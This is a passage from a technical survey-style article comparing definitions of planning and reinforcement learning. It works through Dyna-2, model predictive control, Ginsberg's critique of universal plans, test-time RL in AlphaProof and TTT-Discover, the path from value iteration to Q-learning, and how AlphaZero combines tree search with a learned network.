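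In Go, the features were nearly a million small patterns of stones, from 1×1 to 3×3 points in size. One of these, the "empty triangle", is usually a bad shape but is right in some positions. The permanent memory can learn the general rule, and the transient memory can learn the exception. The transient memory also generalises across the positions in its simulations. If Black needs to connect two groups whenever White threatens to cut them, the transient memory learns this once, while an ordinary search tree must rediscover it in each branch.

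Silver and colleagues tested the program against GnuGo, a standard opponent. The permanent memory alone, trained on 100,000 games of self-play, won 5% of games. The transient memory alone did slightly better than UCT, the leading form of MCTS at the time, and the two memories together did significantly better than UCT. Most of the program's strength therefore came from weights it threw away after each game, though this was partly because patterns of at most 3×3 points are too crude to support a strong permanent policy.

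Dyna-2 includes both families as special cases. It is ordinary Sarsa without the transient memory. Without the permanent memory, and with one feature for each state and action, it can reproduce MCTS if it uses complete returns and a step size of 1/n. In the full algorithm, the transient memory assigns a value to every board position but lasts for one game, so it fits neither the definition of a local solution nor that of a global one.

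### Planning at the moment of decision or in advance

Persistence also affects when an agent does its computation. *Decision-time planning* uses a model to choose an action for the current state when the agent needs it. *Background planning* uses a model to improve a stored solution that covers many states and that the agent can consult later. Decision-time planning usually produces a local solution and background planning a global one, although a program can also save the results of its decision-time searches.

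A decision-time planner has to choose an action in the time the situation allows, and it may repeat the same work if it meets the same state twice. A background planner can work for days before the first decision, but it may spend much of that time on states that never occur. Moerland and colleagues point out that the agent can reach only some states from its starting point, and that an optimal policy would visit even fewer. Background planners can reduce the wasted work by updating only states that the agent has visited or that simulated runs from the start have reached.

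Control engineers widely use a decision-time method called *model predictive control* (MPC). At each step, the controller optimises a sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, carries out only the first, observes the result, and optimises again. Suppose a cart is at distance x from its target, the controller can move it by any amount u between −1 and 1, and it looks one step ahead. It minimises

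(x + u)² + u²

which penalises both the remaining distance and the effort. Without the limits on u, the minimum is at u = −x/2. From x = 3 this would be −1.5, so the controller makes the largest move allowed and the cart goes to 2. Its next moves are −1 and −0.5. If a bump leaves the cart at 1.4 when the plan had it at 1, the next calculation starts from 1.4 and gives −0.7.

*Explicit* MPC solves the same problem for every state in advance. For the cart, the solution is to move by −1 if x is above 2, by 1 if x is below −2, and by −x/2 otherwise. More generally, when the dynamics and limits are linear and the costs are quadratic, the state space divides into regions, each with its own linear formula. The running controller only has to find the right region, which suits fast machines with cheap processors. However, the number of regions can grow quickly. With a horizon of N steps, each planned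 move of the cart can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which allows up to 3ᴺ combinations. For ten steps that is 59,049, although many of these never occur.

The two versions choose the same action in every state, so someone watching only the cart could tell them apart only by their response times. Yet under Moerland and colleagues' definitions, ordinary MPC is planning and explicit MPC is model-based RL, because explicit MPC uses a model and permanently stores a solution for all states. Few control engineers would call explicit MPC reinforcement learning, since the controller learns nothing from experience.

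### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued over whether an agent could store its response to every situation. Marcel Schoppers had proposed in 1987 that robots in unpredictable surroundings should have *universal plans*. A classical plan is a sequence of actions, which fails if something unexpected happens. A universal plan gives an action for each possible situation, so the robot can look at its surroundings, find the matching entry and act. Schoppers illustrated this with a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them over.

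In 1989 Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would be impossibly large. The argument compares the number of possible plans with the number of devices that could store them. An agent with n independent yes-or-no sensors faces 2ⁿ situations. If the plan only has to say whether to act in each, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different plans. A circuit of g logic gates has far fewer possible designs. Each gate is one of 16 types, and each of its two inputs comes from one of the g gates or n sensors. With one output, there are therefore at most

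16ᵍ (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

circuits. To have as many circuits as plans, g has to grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. This works out at about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million for 30. Allowing slightly wrong actions does not help, because the calculation already assumes that the plan need only decide whether to act at all.

The proof concerns plans in general, and a particular plan may be much simpler. A plan to brake whenever one sensor detects an obstacle needs almost no circuitry, however many other sensors there are. Ginsberg accepted this but doubted that interesting tasks were so simple. One example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9!, or 362,880, situations. Nils Nilsson had found a compact universal plan for this task, but only by giving the agent special sensors, one of which reported which block to move first. Ginsberg thought that most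 of the planning went into producing such sensor readings. In chess, a universal planner has to prepare for every reply, including bad ones, whereas a player can plan to win the opponent's queen and work out the rest later.

Two replies appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, David Chapman objected that Ginsberg had wrongly extended his criticism of universal plans to Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and Chapman that played a video game. Chapman did not defend universal plans themselves. As evidence for his objection, he described Blockhead, a program similar to Pengi that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) presented universal plans as a trade of space for time, because storing reactions for whole classes of situations takes memory but makes the average response faster. Schoppers considered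 both extremes of this trade undesirable and argued for moving some way towards storage. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000) describes this defence as based largely on the fact that planning problems have structure, which a count of arbitrary functions ignores.

The positions were closer than the papers' titles suggest. Ginsberg did not object to preparing for every reasonably likely contingency, as long as the agent could plan again when something else happened. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Chess endgame tables belong to the second group, because a program looks up a position if it is in the tables and searches if it isn't.

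Neural networks have since weakened the argument about size. TD-Gammon played well with about 8,000 weights, which would be impossible if good backgammon play were an arbitrary function of the position. But TD-Gammon's plan was approximate, and Ginsberg separately objected to approximate plans because an agent that only looks up its actions cannot use extra time to choose better ones. Dyna-2 supports that objection, since adding simulation at run time greatly improved its performance over using permanent memory alone.

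### Training for a single problem

Besides storing a solution or computing one on the spot, an agent can also train at the moment of decision. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces *test-time training* to a 2020 method for image classifiers. Before classifying an image, the method briefly trained the network to predict how far that image had been rotated. *Test-time RL* applies the same idea with rewards, and Hubert and colleagues cite David Silver's 2009 thesis on Go as an early example.

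AlphaProof uses it for its hardest problems. The system writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests steps and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a tree search tries out the suggested steps. The main training covered about 80 million formal problems. If the trained network still fails on a problem after a long search, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions. It then trains a copy of the network on the problem and its variants, using essentially the same RL algorithm as in the main training. It stops working on the variants once it has a proof of the original problem.

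Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry. The times are averages per problem on Google's AI chips (TPUs).

| Method | Computation per problem | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

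Test-time RL used at least 100 times as much computation as the longest search, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from learning and how much from extra computation. In these tests, the network also trained on many target problems at once, so the adapted network was not specific to one problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of test-time RL.

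*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method that trains a language model on one problem with a numerical score, such as making code for a graphics chip run faster. The model makes 512 attempts, the method updates a small set of added weights to favour what worked, and this repeats 50 times, at a cost of about $500 per run. On the graphics-chip task, the trained model's solutions ended up better than the best from an equal number of attempts (25,600) by the same model without this training. On one type of chip, the resulting code took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

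TTT-Discover, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, changes the usual RL objective because the goal is one excellent solution, and the policy is "merely a means" to finding it. Suppose one policy always scores 5, while another scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Standard RL favours the first, which averages 5 against the second's 1. TTT-Discover instead maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the score and β sets how strongly high scores count. With β = 1, this objective is 5 for the first policy and about 7.7 for the second, so training favours the second. The method also restarts from promising earlier solutions, which it rates by the best result they have led to.

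The algorithm is learning by any ordinary standard, since it adjusts weights by gradient descent and carries over what it gains from one attempt to the next. But the solution is nearly local, because the new weights have to work for only one problem and are not needed after the run produces its answer. They serve the same purpose as a search tree, except that they can generalise between attempts.

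The solution is only nearly local for two reasons. First, the training starts from weights learned earlier on a huge range of problems, so it adjusts a global solution, much as Dyna-2's transient memory does. Second, if we treat the single problem as the whole MDP, the adapted network assigns probabilities to actions in every state of that MDP, as a global solution would. Under Moerland and colleagues' definitions, the complete system is model-based RL because it stores the starting network. If the same training started from random weights and the weights were deleted afterwards, it would count as planning, although the updates would be identical.

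Some agents now update their weights during a task. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes a language-model agent that trains a small set of added weights on text from its current episode and uses them only for that episode. The agent's own behaviour produces much of this text, so an agent that gets stuck can train on its failed actions and repeat them more. The method reduces this risk by giving less weight to phrases that appeared in earlier updates. *ReTTT* (2026) also uses weights that last for one episode, but trains them on procedures the agent has extracted from its experience and checked. Each update includes all new or revised procedures and a limited sample of old ones.

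Replaying old material matters because training on new problems can damage a network's existing abilities. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a form of test-time RL that has no answer key and rewards the model's most frequent answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the adapted models could no longer find some solutions they had been able to find before, and periodically retraining them on problems they had already mastered reduced this loss. Such forgetting does little harm if the weights are discarded after one problem, but it becomes a serious problem if the agent keeps them and uses them for everything that follows.

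## Is value iteration planning or reinforcement learning?

Value iteration works from a full description of the MDP, as planners usually do, and keeps a value for every state, as RL algorithms usually do. Researchers agree on how it works but not on which field it belongs to. Only a few changes are needed to turn it into Q-learning, which is RL under any definition. Making those changes one at a time shows where the border between planning and learning falls under each definition.

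### How value iteration works

Value iteration turns the Bellman optimality equation into an update rule and applies it to every state, over and over. One pass through all the states is a *sweep*. In the basic version, each sweep uses only the values from the sweep before. Starting from zero, the three-state example goes as follows:

| Sweep | V(L) | V(R) | V(S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
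| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 8.1 |

S reaches its final value only in the second sweep, because the first sweep computes it from the initial zeros. The third sweep changes no values, so the algorithm stops sweeping. It then looks one step ahead from each state and stores the best action.

In this example, value iteration reaches the exact values because every run ends after two steps. If the agent can return to a state, the estimates may only approach the exact values. Suppose a state W has a single action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads back to W. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of W is 10. Starting from 0, the first three sweeps give estimates of 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so the error shrinks from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29.

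In any finite MDP with γ below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If no estimate is off by more than e, then no average of estimates is off by more than e, and discounting reduces this bound to γe. Taking the best action cannot increase the bound. Value iteration therefore converges to V∗ from any starting values, though it can be slow when γ is close to 1. Getting W's value to within 0.01 takes 66 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and 917 with γ = 0.99.

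With n states and k actions, a sweep takes on the order of n²k operations, because each action in each state can lead to as many as n next states. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is up to 4 million terms. A sweep takes far fewer operations if each action has only a few possible outcomes. The three-state example needs five terms per sweep, one for each row of its table. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) note in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey linking MDPs to AI research on planning, that after some finite number of sweeps the action that looks best in each state is optimal, even if the values are still changing.

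### Rival definitions

Moerland and colleagues classify value iteration as model-based RL because it stores a global solution. They count any algorithm that does this as RL, and only those that use a model and store just a local solution as planning. They propose this distinction to settle the borderline cases, and acknowledge that dynamic programming has long been considered a bridge between the two fields.

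Value iteration is instead planning under Sutton and Barto's distinction between simulated and real experience, because it gets all its transitions from the model. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter from a draft of their textbook, defines planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. Sutton and Barto also consider how long an algorithm keeps its results, but only as one way planning methods differ.

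A third definition depends on whether the algorithm receives the MDP as input. Boutilier and colleagues, like many RL theorists, treat finding a policy for a known MDP as planning. Strehl, Li and Littman's *PAC Reinforcement Learning Bounds for RTDP and Rand-RTDP* (2006) describes value iteration as a traditional planning algorithm and says that a learning algorithm, as typically defined, does not receive the rewards and transition probabilities.

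It is natural to call value iteration planning because it works out what to do before the agent acts, as an example by Boutilier and colleagues shows. An office robot can fetch and deliver mail or coffee. Delivering the mail always works, and the robot then earns 1 per step for having no mail waiting. Delivering coffee works only 30% of the time, but the robot earns 3 per step once it has met the request. With two steps left, value iteration has the robot pick up the mail, because a certain delivery is worth 1 and a single attempt to deliver coffee is worth 0.9. With three steps left, it has the robot get coffee, because there is time for two delivery attempts, which are worth 2.43, while the mail is worth 2.

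Boutilier and colleagues also note that value iteration covers every state, including those the robot could never reach from where it starts, whereas forward search considers only reachable states. They treat this as a difference between two planning methods, and as one reason AI planners had made little use of dynamic programming. Moerland and colleagues use much the same difference to separate planning from reinforcement learning.

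As with test-time training, the storage definition makes the classification depend on what happens after the computation. A program that runs value iteration to find one route and then deletes the values keeps no global solution. Under the other two definitions, value iteration is planning whether or not the program keeps the values.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "learning". Value iteration learns nothing new about the problem, since V∗ follows from the probabilities and rewards it started with, but once it has finished, the agent can act well in every state without further search. AI researchers call this kind of improvement "speedup learning". *Explanation-Based Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich and Flann, 1997) describes applying RL methods to speedup learning problems, in which the program has a full description of what its actions do. It compares these methods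 with explanation-based learning, which generalises from worked examples by reasoning about why they succeeded. Both carry information backwards from the goal, but most RL methods do so one state at a time, whereas explanation-based methods work on whole regions of states.

Other researchers define RL as a kind of problem. In a widely cited survey, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe it as the problem an agent faces when it must learn behaviour through trial and error. Under this definition, value iteration by itself is neither RL nor planning. A program that is given the probabilities does not face an RL problem, but an agent that estimated them from its own trials could use value iteration to help solve one.

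### From value iteration to Q-learning

The first change is to drop the sweeps. *Asynchronous* value iteration backs up one state at a time, in any order, using the latest estimates. It still converges as long as it never permanently stops updating any state. In the three-state example, backing up only S would leave its value at zero forever. None of the classifications change, because the algorithm still has the model and a table of all states and uses no real experience.

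Since any order will do, the agent can update states in the order it visits them. This idea first appeared in search, in an algorithm called *learning real-time A∗* (LRTA∗). Korf (1988), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, designed it for agents that know what each move does but must start moving before they can search all the way to the goal. The agent begins with a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining cost from each state. At each step, it adds the cost of each possible move to the estimate for the state that move leads to. It stores the lowest total as its new estimate for the current state and makes the corresponding move.

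Suppose a robot in a hall can enter a closet, which is a dead end, or take the stairs, which are two moves from the goal. Every move costs 1, and the heuristic estimates the remaining cost as 1 from the hall, 1 from the closet and 2 from the stairs. The robot adds the cost of each move to the estimate for the place it leads to, picks the move with the lowest total, and stores that total as the new estimate for the place it is leaving. The total is 2 for the closet and 3 for the stairs, so the robot stores 2 for the hall and enters the closet. The only way out is back to the hall, so it stores 3 for the closet and returns. The total for the closet is now 4, so the robot takes the stairs. If it had kept its original estimates, it would have gone back and forth forever. Geffner and Bonet (1998), in *Solving Large POMDPs using Real Time Dynamic Programming*, note that greedy search with a fixed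 heuristic can get trapped in such loops.

LRTA∗ keeps its estimates from one attempt to the next, and Korf proved that they converge. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, the estimates become exact along the optimal paths.

Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995), in *Learning to Act Using Real-Time Dynamic Programming*, extended LRTA∗ to actions with uncertain outcomes. In *real-time dynamic programming* (RTDP), the agent uses the model to make an expected backup of its current state, takes the action that looks best, and repeats this in the next state. Barto and his colleagues used the theory of asynchronous dynamic programming to prove that RTDP achieves optimal behaviour in several classes of problems.

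RTDP can save a lot of computation by ignoring irrelevant states. Suppose that going left in the three-state example led to a new state M with a thousand more states behind it. The agent starts with optimistic estimates of 6 for M, 6 for L and 12 for R. At S, it estimates that going left is worth 5.4 and going right is worth 9.72, so it goes right. As it visits R and occasionally L, their estimates fall to 10 and 5, and the estimate for going right falls to 8.1, which is still above 5.4, so the agent never goes left. Its behaviour is optimal even though it has never updated M or the states behind it, all of which value iteration would update in every sweep.

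Strehl and colleagues call RTDP "strictly" a planning algorithm because it receives the MDP as input, but they also consider it something between planning and learning. Like many learners, the agent follows a single path through the MDP, updates only the states it visits and improves as it goes. But its experience only determines which states it updates, and gives it no new information about the MDP. When it slips from S into L, its estimate of the chance of slipping stays at 0.2, the value it was given. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the agent even ignores the rewards it receives, because the model already contains them.

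RTDP resembles learning more than value iteration does because it improves by acting, but it also resembles planning more because it stores fewer states. Helmert and Röger's lecture slides, *Planning and Optimization F6. Real-time Dynamic Programming*, contrast asynchronous value iteration, which keeps a table of all states, with RTDP, which builds up a table of only the relevant ones. Like the table in Samuel's rote learning, RTDP's table lasts but is incomplete, so it is neither a local nor a global solution as Moerland and colleagues define them.

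The next change is to replace expected backups with sample backups. Sutton and Barto describe a simple algorithm of this kind, *Q-planning*, which repeats three steps:

1. Choose a state and an action at random.
2. Ask the model for a sampled next state and reward.
3. Apply the Q-learning update to the result.

Suppose Q(S, right) is already correct at 8.1 and the step size is 0.1. If the model returns L, the estimate drops to 7.74, and if it then returns R, the estimate rises to about 7.87. An expected backup would have left the estimate at 8.1. Q-planning converges to the optimal policy for the model if it keeps trying every state and action and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. It falls into the same category as value iteration under all three definitions because it uses a given model, keeps a table of all states and needs no real experience.

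The same change can also reduce the computation RTDP needs. An expected backup in RTDP may have to go through every state in the MDP if an action can lead to any of them. Strehl and colleagues introduced Rand-RTDP, which averages over a limited number of sampled next states instead. If the required accuracy and other quantities are fixed, its computation per step grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of states.

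The last change replaces the model with the real environment, which turns Q-planning into *Q-learning*. The update rule stays the same, so both algorithms would produce identical estimates if they started with the same table and received the same transitions in the same order. However, a Q-learning agent has only irreversible access, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that currently look worse. Otherwise, it might never discover that one of them is better.

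For Sutton and Barto, this step turns planning into learning because the experience is now real. For Strehl and colleagues, it does so because the algorithm no longer receives the MDP. Moerland and colleagues already classify value iteration as RL, so for them this step only changes the algorithm from model-based to model-free.

The step also changes the value the algorithm converges to. If the model wrongly gives a 0.6 chance of reaching R, Q-planning converges to 7.2 for going right, and more planning will not correct the error. Q-learning converges to 8.1, the value in the real environment, but it needs real trials to get there.

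*Experience replay* falls between Q-planning and Q-learning. The agent stores its real transitions and applies the Q-learning update to them repeatedly. In their survey, Moerland and colleagues do not count this as model-based RL, because stored transitions only reproduce what the agent has observed, whereas a model can generate new data. But some simple models have the same limitation. Dyna-Q, which Sutton and Barto use to illustrate planning with a learned model, records the last result of each action in each state. It plans only with actions it has already tried in that state, so its simulated transitions are all copies of real ones.

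### The four combinations

Moerland and colleagues' two tests give four combinations:

| | No global solution | Global solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a model | Planning, such as MCTS | Model-based RL, such as value iteration |
| Uses no model | No named category | Model-free RL, such as Q-learning |

Moerland and colleagues do not name methods that use neither a model nor a global solution. They argue that without a model, an agent cannot build a local solution larger than a single step, because it has to move on after each action. If it also discards that step, it keeps nothing that could improve its next decision. An agent that acts at random would fit this description, but it doesn't solve the decision problem.

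The argument is weaker when the agent returns to the same states within a run. Suppose leaving L or R took the agent back to S, and a run consisted of 50 such rounds. An agent without a model could average its returns for going left and right, use the averages to choose better in later rounds, and delete them at the end of the run. In a large MDP, these temporary estimates would cover only the states visited in that run. An agent can therefore build a local solution without a model, although deleting it wastes experience that would be useful in the next run.

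The table below applies the three definitions to seven algorithms. MCTS and Q-planning are assumed to be given a model, while Dyna-Q learns its model and also applies Q-learning to real transitions.

| Algorithm | By storage (Moerland and colleagues) | By source of experience (Sutton and Barto) | By whether the MDP is given (Boutilier and colleagues, Strehl and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
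| MCTS | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| Value iteration | Model-based RL | Planning | Planning |
| Asynchronous value iteration | Model-based RL | Planning | Planning |
| RTDP | Unclear | Planning | Planning |
| Q-planning | Model-based RL | Planning | Planning |
| Dyna-Q | Model-based RL | Both | Learning |
| Q-learning | Model-free RL | Learning | Learning |

All three definitions agree on MCTS and Q-learning. The definitions by experience and by input differ only on Dyna-Q. Sutton and Barto classify Dyna-Q's updates from the learned model as planning and its updates from real transitions as learning. A theorist who classifies agents by what they receive at the start would call the whole agent a learner.

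### Problems with the storage definition

Moerland and colleagues do not always follow their own definitions. When they compare well-known algorithms, they list value iteration with the planning methods. They concede that it is "technically model-based RL under our definitions", but put it first because it is a core algorithm. They also list Labeled RTDP, a variant of RTDP that marks states whose values have settled, as a planning method with a local solution. Elsewhere, they describe Korf's work on LRTA∗ as one of the first papers on model-based RL, although LRTA∗ and RTDP store their estimates in much the same way.

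Moerland and colleagues also use a different test in their survey of model-based RL. They write in the July 2020 version that the key difference between planning and RL is whether the model is known. They find this wording "somewhat confusing" and explain that a known model means reversible access. Value iteration is planning by this test. But the survey defines model-based RL as using a model, known or learned, and learning a global policy or value function. Value iteration also fits that definition if calculating values from known probabilities counts as learning them.

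These inconsistencies are minor, but they show how strong the habit is of calling value iteration planning, even among researchers who propose calling it something else. It is harder to decide what counts as a stored solution. A route planner that uses A∗ may estimate the remaining distance as the straight-line distance to the destination. The formula is permanent and gives an estimate for every location, but nobody would call A∗ with such a formula RL. Moerland and colleagues partly answer this by describing a global solution as something the algorithm gradually updates, whereas the formula never changes.

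SOLIS, a recent chess program, is harder to classify. In *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) trained its neural network on 5 million positions to place those with similar winning chances close together, using estimates from Stockfish, a strong chess engine. SOLIS searches a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by how far they lie in the direction that leads from lost positions to won ones. It uses the rules of chess as a model and permanently stores a trained network that can score any position, so under the storage definition it is arguably model-based RL. But it learned from another program's evaluations, not from rewards or trial and error, and the paper contrasts it with methods that train policies or value functions.

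Hamara and colleagues adopt Moerland and colleagues' definitions. They summarize RL methods as typically lacking reversible access and "as a result" learning a global solution. But value iteration stores its results even though it has a complete model, so the lack of a model cannot be the only reason to store a solution.

### What each definition is useful for

The storage definition is the most informative about an agent in operation because it shows how much memory the agent needs, whether it has to compute before acting, and whether it can benefit from earlier visits to a state. It also distinguishes algorithms that otherwise look alike. Moerland and colleagues compare MCTS with REINFORCE, a model-free method that runs its policy to the end of each episode and makes actions more likely when they lead to high returns. Both use complete runs and back up the results in the same way. Apart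 from how they explore, the main difference in this comparison is that MCTS stores the results in a temporary tree, while REINFORCE uses them to update a policy for all states.

Sutton and Barto's definition is better for analysing the parts of an agent, because an engineer who knows which updates came from a model also knows which ones an error in that model could have spoiled. The definition's weakness is that "real" can be ambiguous. An emulator is the real environment for a program that will only ever play a video game in it, but the same transitions are simulated if the emulator stands in for a physical machine.

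Asking whether the MDP is given is most useful for deciding what to measure. Theorists measure computation and memory when it is given, and also count samples or mistakes when it isn't, because the agent then has to act to find out how the environment works. But using this question strictly to separate planning from RL gives odd results. TD-Gammon, one of the best-known successes of RL, would count as a planner because it trained on games it generated from the known rules of backgammon.

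Strehl and colleagues classified RTDP as a planner but evaluated it with a measure designed for learners. They counted the steps at which the agent's policy was worse than optimal by more than a chosen amount ε. For a slightly modified version of RTDP that starts with optimistic values and skips very small updates, they proved that this count is very likely to stay below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ). Unlike a learner, which makes such mistakes partly because it lacks information about the environment, RTDP makes them only because it acts before finishing its calculations. It could avoid them by running value iteration before its first move.

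## Why does AlphaZero both search and learn?

AlphaZero is the other disputed case. Like RTDP, it starts with a complete description of its problem, because its programmers gave it the rules of the game. But chess, shogi and Go have far too many positions to list, so it could not run value iteration before its first move. Instead, it combines two approximate methods. A neural network, which learns from games the program plays against itself, estimates how good any position is and which moves are promising. A tree search then improves on these estimates for the current position.

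*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced this combination of search and learning in AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalised it into AlphaZero. The two programs choose moves and learn in nearly the same way.

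### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Given a position, the network returns a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is. The search is a form of MCTS. For every move in its tree, the program stores the number of visits N, the average value Q of the positions it has found beyond that move, and the network's probability P. Each simulation has three steps:

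1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expansion and evaluation.** It adds this position to the tree and runs the network on it once, which gives a value for the position and a probability for each move from it.
3. **Backup.** For every move on the path, it adds 1 to N and includes the new value in Q. It reverses the sign of the value at alternate levels, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

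The selection rule is called PUCT, and its second term is

U(s, a) = c P(s, a) √(total visits to moves at s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where c sets how much the program explores. U is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. As a move collects visits, its U shrinks and Q decides. Older MCTS programs evaluated a new position by playing on to the end of the game, often with partly random moves. AlphaZero uses v instead.

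Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With c = 1, the figures after 16 simulations might be:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The next simulation goes through B, although the network gave A twice the probability. If it ends at a position worth 0.5 to the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average rises to (5 × 0.20 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.25. B's U falls to 0.18 because B now has six visits. C's U rises slightly with every simulation that goes through A or B, so the program will eventually try C again.

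If the averages then stay at 0.10, 0.25 and 0, A will have about 104 visits after 800 simulations, B about 686 and C about 10. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. In a match, it plays the move with the most visits, here B. Visit counts are a safer guide than averages because a move with two visits can have a high average by luck, whereas a move gets hundreds of visits only if it keeps scoring well. In training, AlphaZero picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, which makes the games more varied. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, so that it sometimes explores a move to which the network gives a very low probability.

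### How the network learns from the search

When a training game ends, the program has a record of each position, the share π of visits that each move received there, and the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The sum is over moves.

The second term pulls the network's probabilities towards the visit shares, which in the example are 0.13 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.01 for C. The term equals 1.12 with the network's original probabilities and falls to its minimum, 0.44, when the probabilities match the shares. The network calculates its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the gradient of this term with respect to the scores is p − π. A training step therefore pushes the score of B up with a strength of 0.56, and the scores of A and C down with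 strengths of 0.47 and 0.09. The next time the program reaches this position or a similar one, its search will start with a higher probability for B.

The first term pulls v towards the result. If v was 0.1 and the player won, the squared error is 0.81. One result is weak evidence about a position from early in a game, but over many games the best value for v is the average result. If the player wins 60% of games from such positions and loses 40%, the average is 0.2.

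Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration. Search improves the network's policy, the games are used to evaluate the improved policy, and training teaches the network to match that policy and predict the game results. Because both sides search in these games, v predicts the results of a stronger player than the network alone.

Anthony, Tian and Barber had introduced a very similar method in 2017 called *expert iteration*, in which a network (the apprentice) learns to imitate tree search (the expert). Their program played the board game Hex. Samuel's checkers program had used the same principle, but only to adjust its scores for positions towards the results of deeper searches. Expert iteration and AlphaZero also learn which moves to search.

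Producing good training examples takes far more computation than learning from them. To learn each game, AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play and 64 newer ones to update the network. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours.

### Why its makers call it reinforcement learning

The tree is AlphaZero's local solution. After each move, the program keeps only the branch below the move it played, and it deletes the whole tree when the game ends. The network is the global solution, since it gives probabilities and a value for any position. Its weights carry over from game to game, so the 686 visits to B still affect them after the tree is deleted.

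*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al.), the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, calls the program a "reinforcement learning and search algorithm". DeepMind (2017) also presented AlphaGo Zero as a new form of reinforcement learning. The rules specify which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won a finished game, but not which unfinished positions are good. AlphaZero learns that by trial and error, from a reward at the end of each game, which is how RL agents usually learn. DeepMind uses "reinforcement learning" for this way of learning, whether or not the program knows the rules.

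How AlphaZero is classified depends on the definition used, much as it does for value iteration. Moerland and colleagues' definition makes it model-based RL, while theorists who classify algorithms by whether they receive the MDP as input would call it a planner. Under Sutton and Barto's definition, the search is planning, and the training games are real experience if self-play counts as acting in the real environment.

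AlphaZero stops learning when training ends, so its network's weights are fixed during a match. The network then serves as a heuristic for the search, like straight-line distance in a route planner that uses A∗. Someone who knew only the match program could reasonably call it a planner with an unusually good heuristic.

### How search and the network help each other

The network misjudges some positions, and search can correct these mistakes by looking at the positions that follow. In the example, the network preferred A, but the positions that followed B were better. In one of AlphaZero's wins against the chess engine Stockfish, the search likewise favoured one pawn move for a time before settling on another.

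The network's values further down the tree contain errors too. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that MCTS reduces the effect of these errors by averaging many values. Alpha-beta search, which Stockfish used, takes the value of the best move for the side to play at each position, so it can carry the largest errors up to the root. Suppose 100 positions are equally good, and the network's errors on them are independent and typically about 0.3 in size. The average of its 100 estimates is off by about 0.03, but the highest estimate is about 0.75 too high. Real errors cancel less completely, because a network tends to misjudge similar positions in the same way.

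The network in turn makes search practical. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 ways to play one move for each side, more than AlphaZero's 800 simulations could cover. The network's probabilities concentrate the simulations on a few moves, so the program can look much further ahead along those lines, and its value estimates mean the program doesn't have to play each line to the end. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won more games than it lost when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

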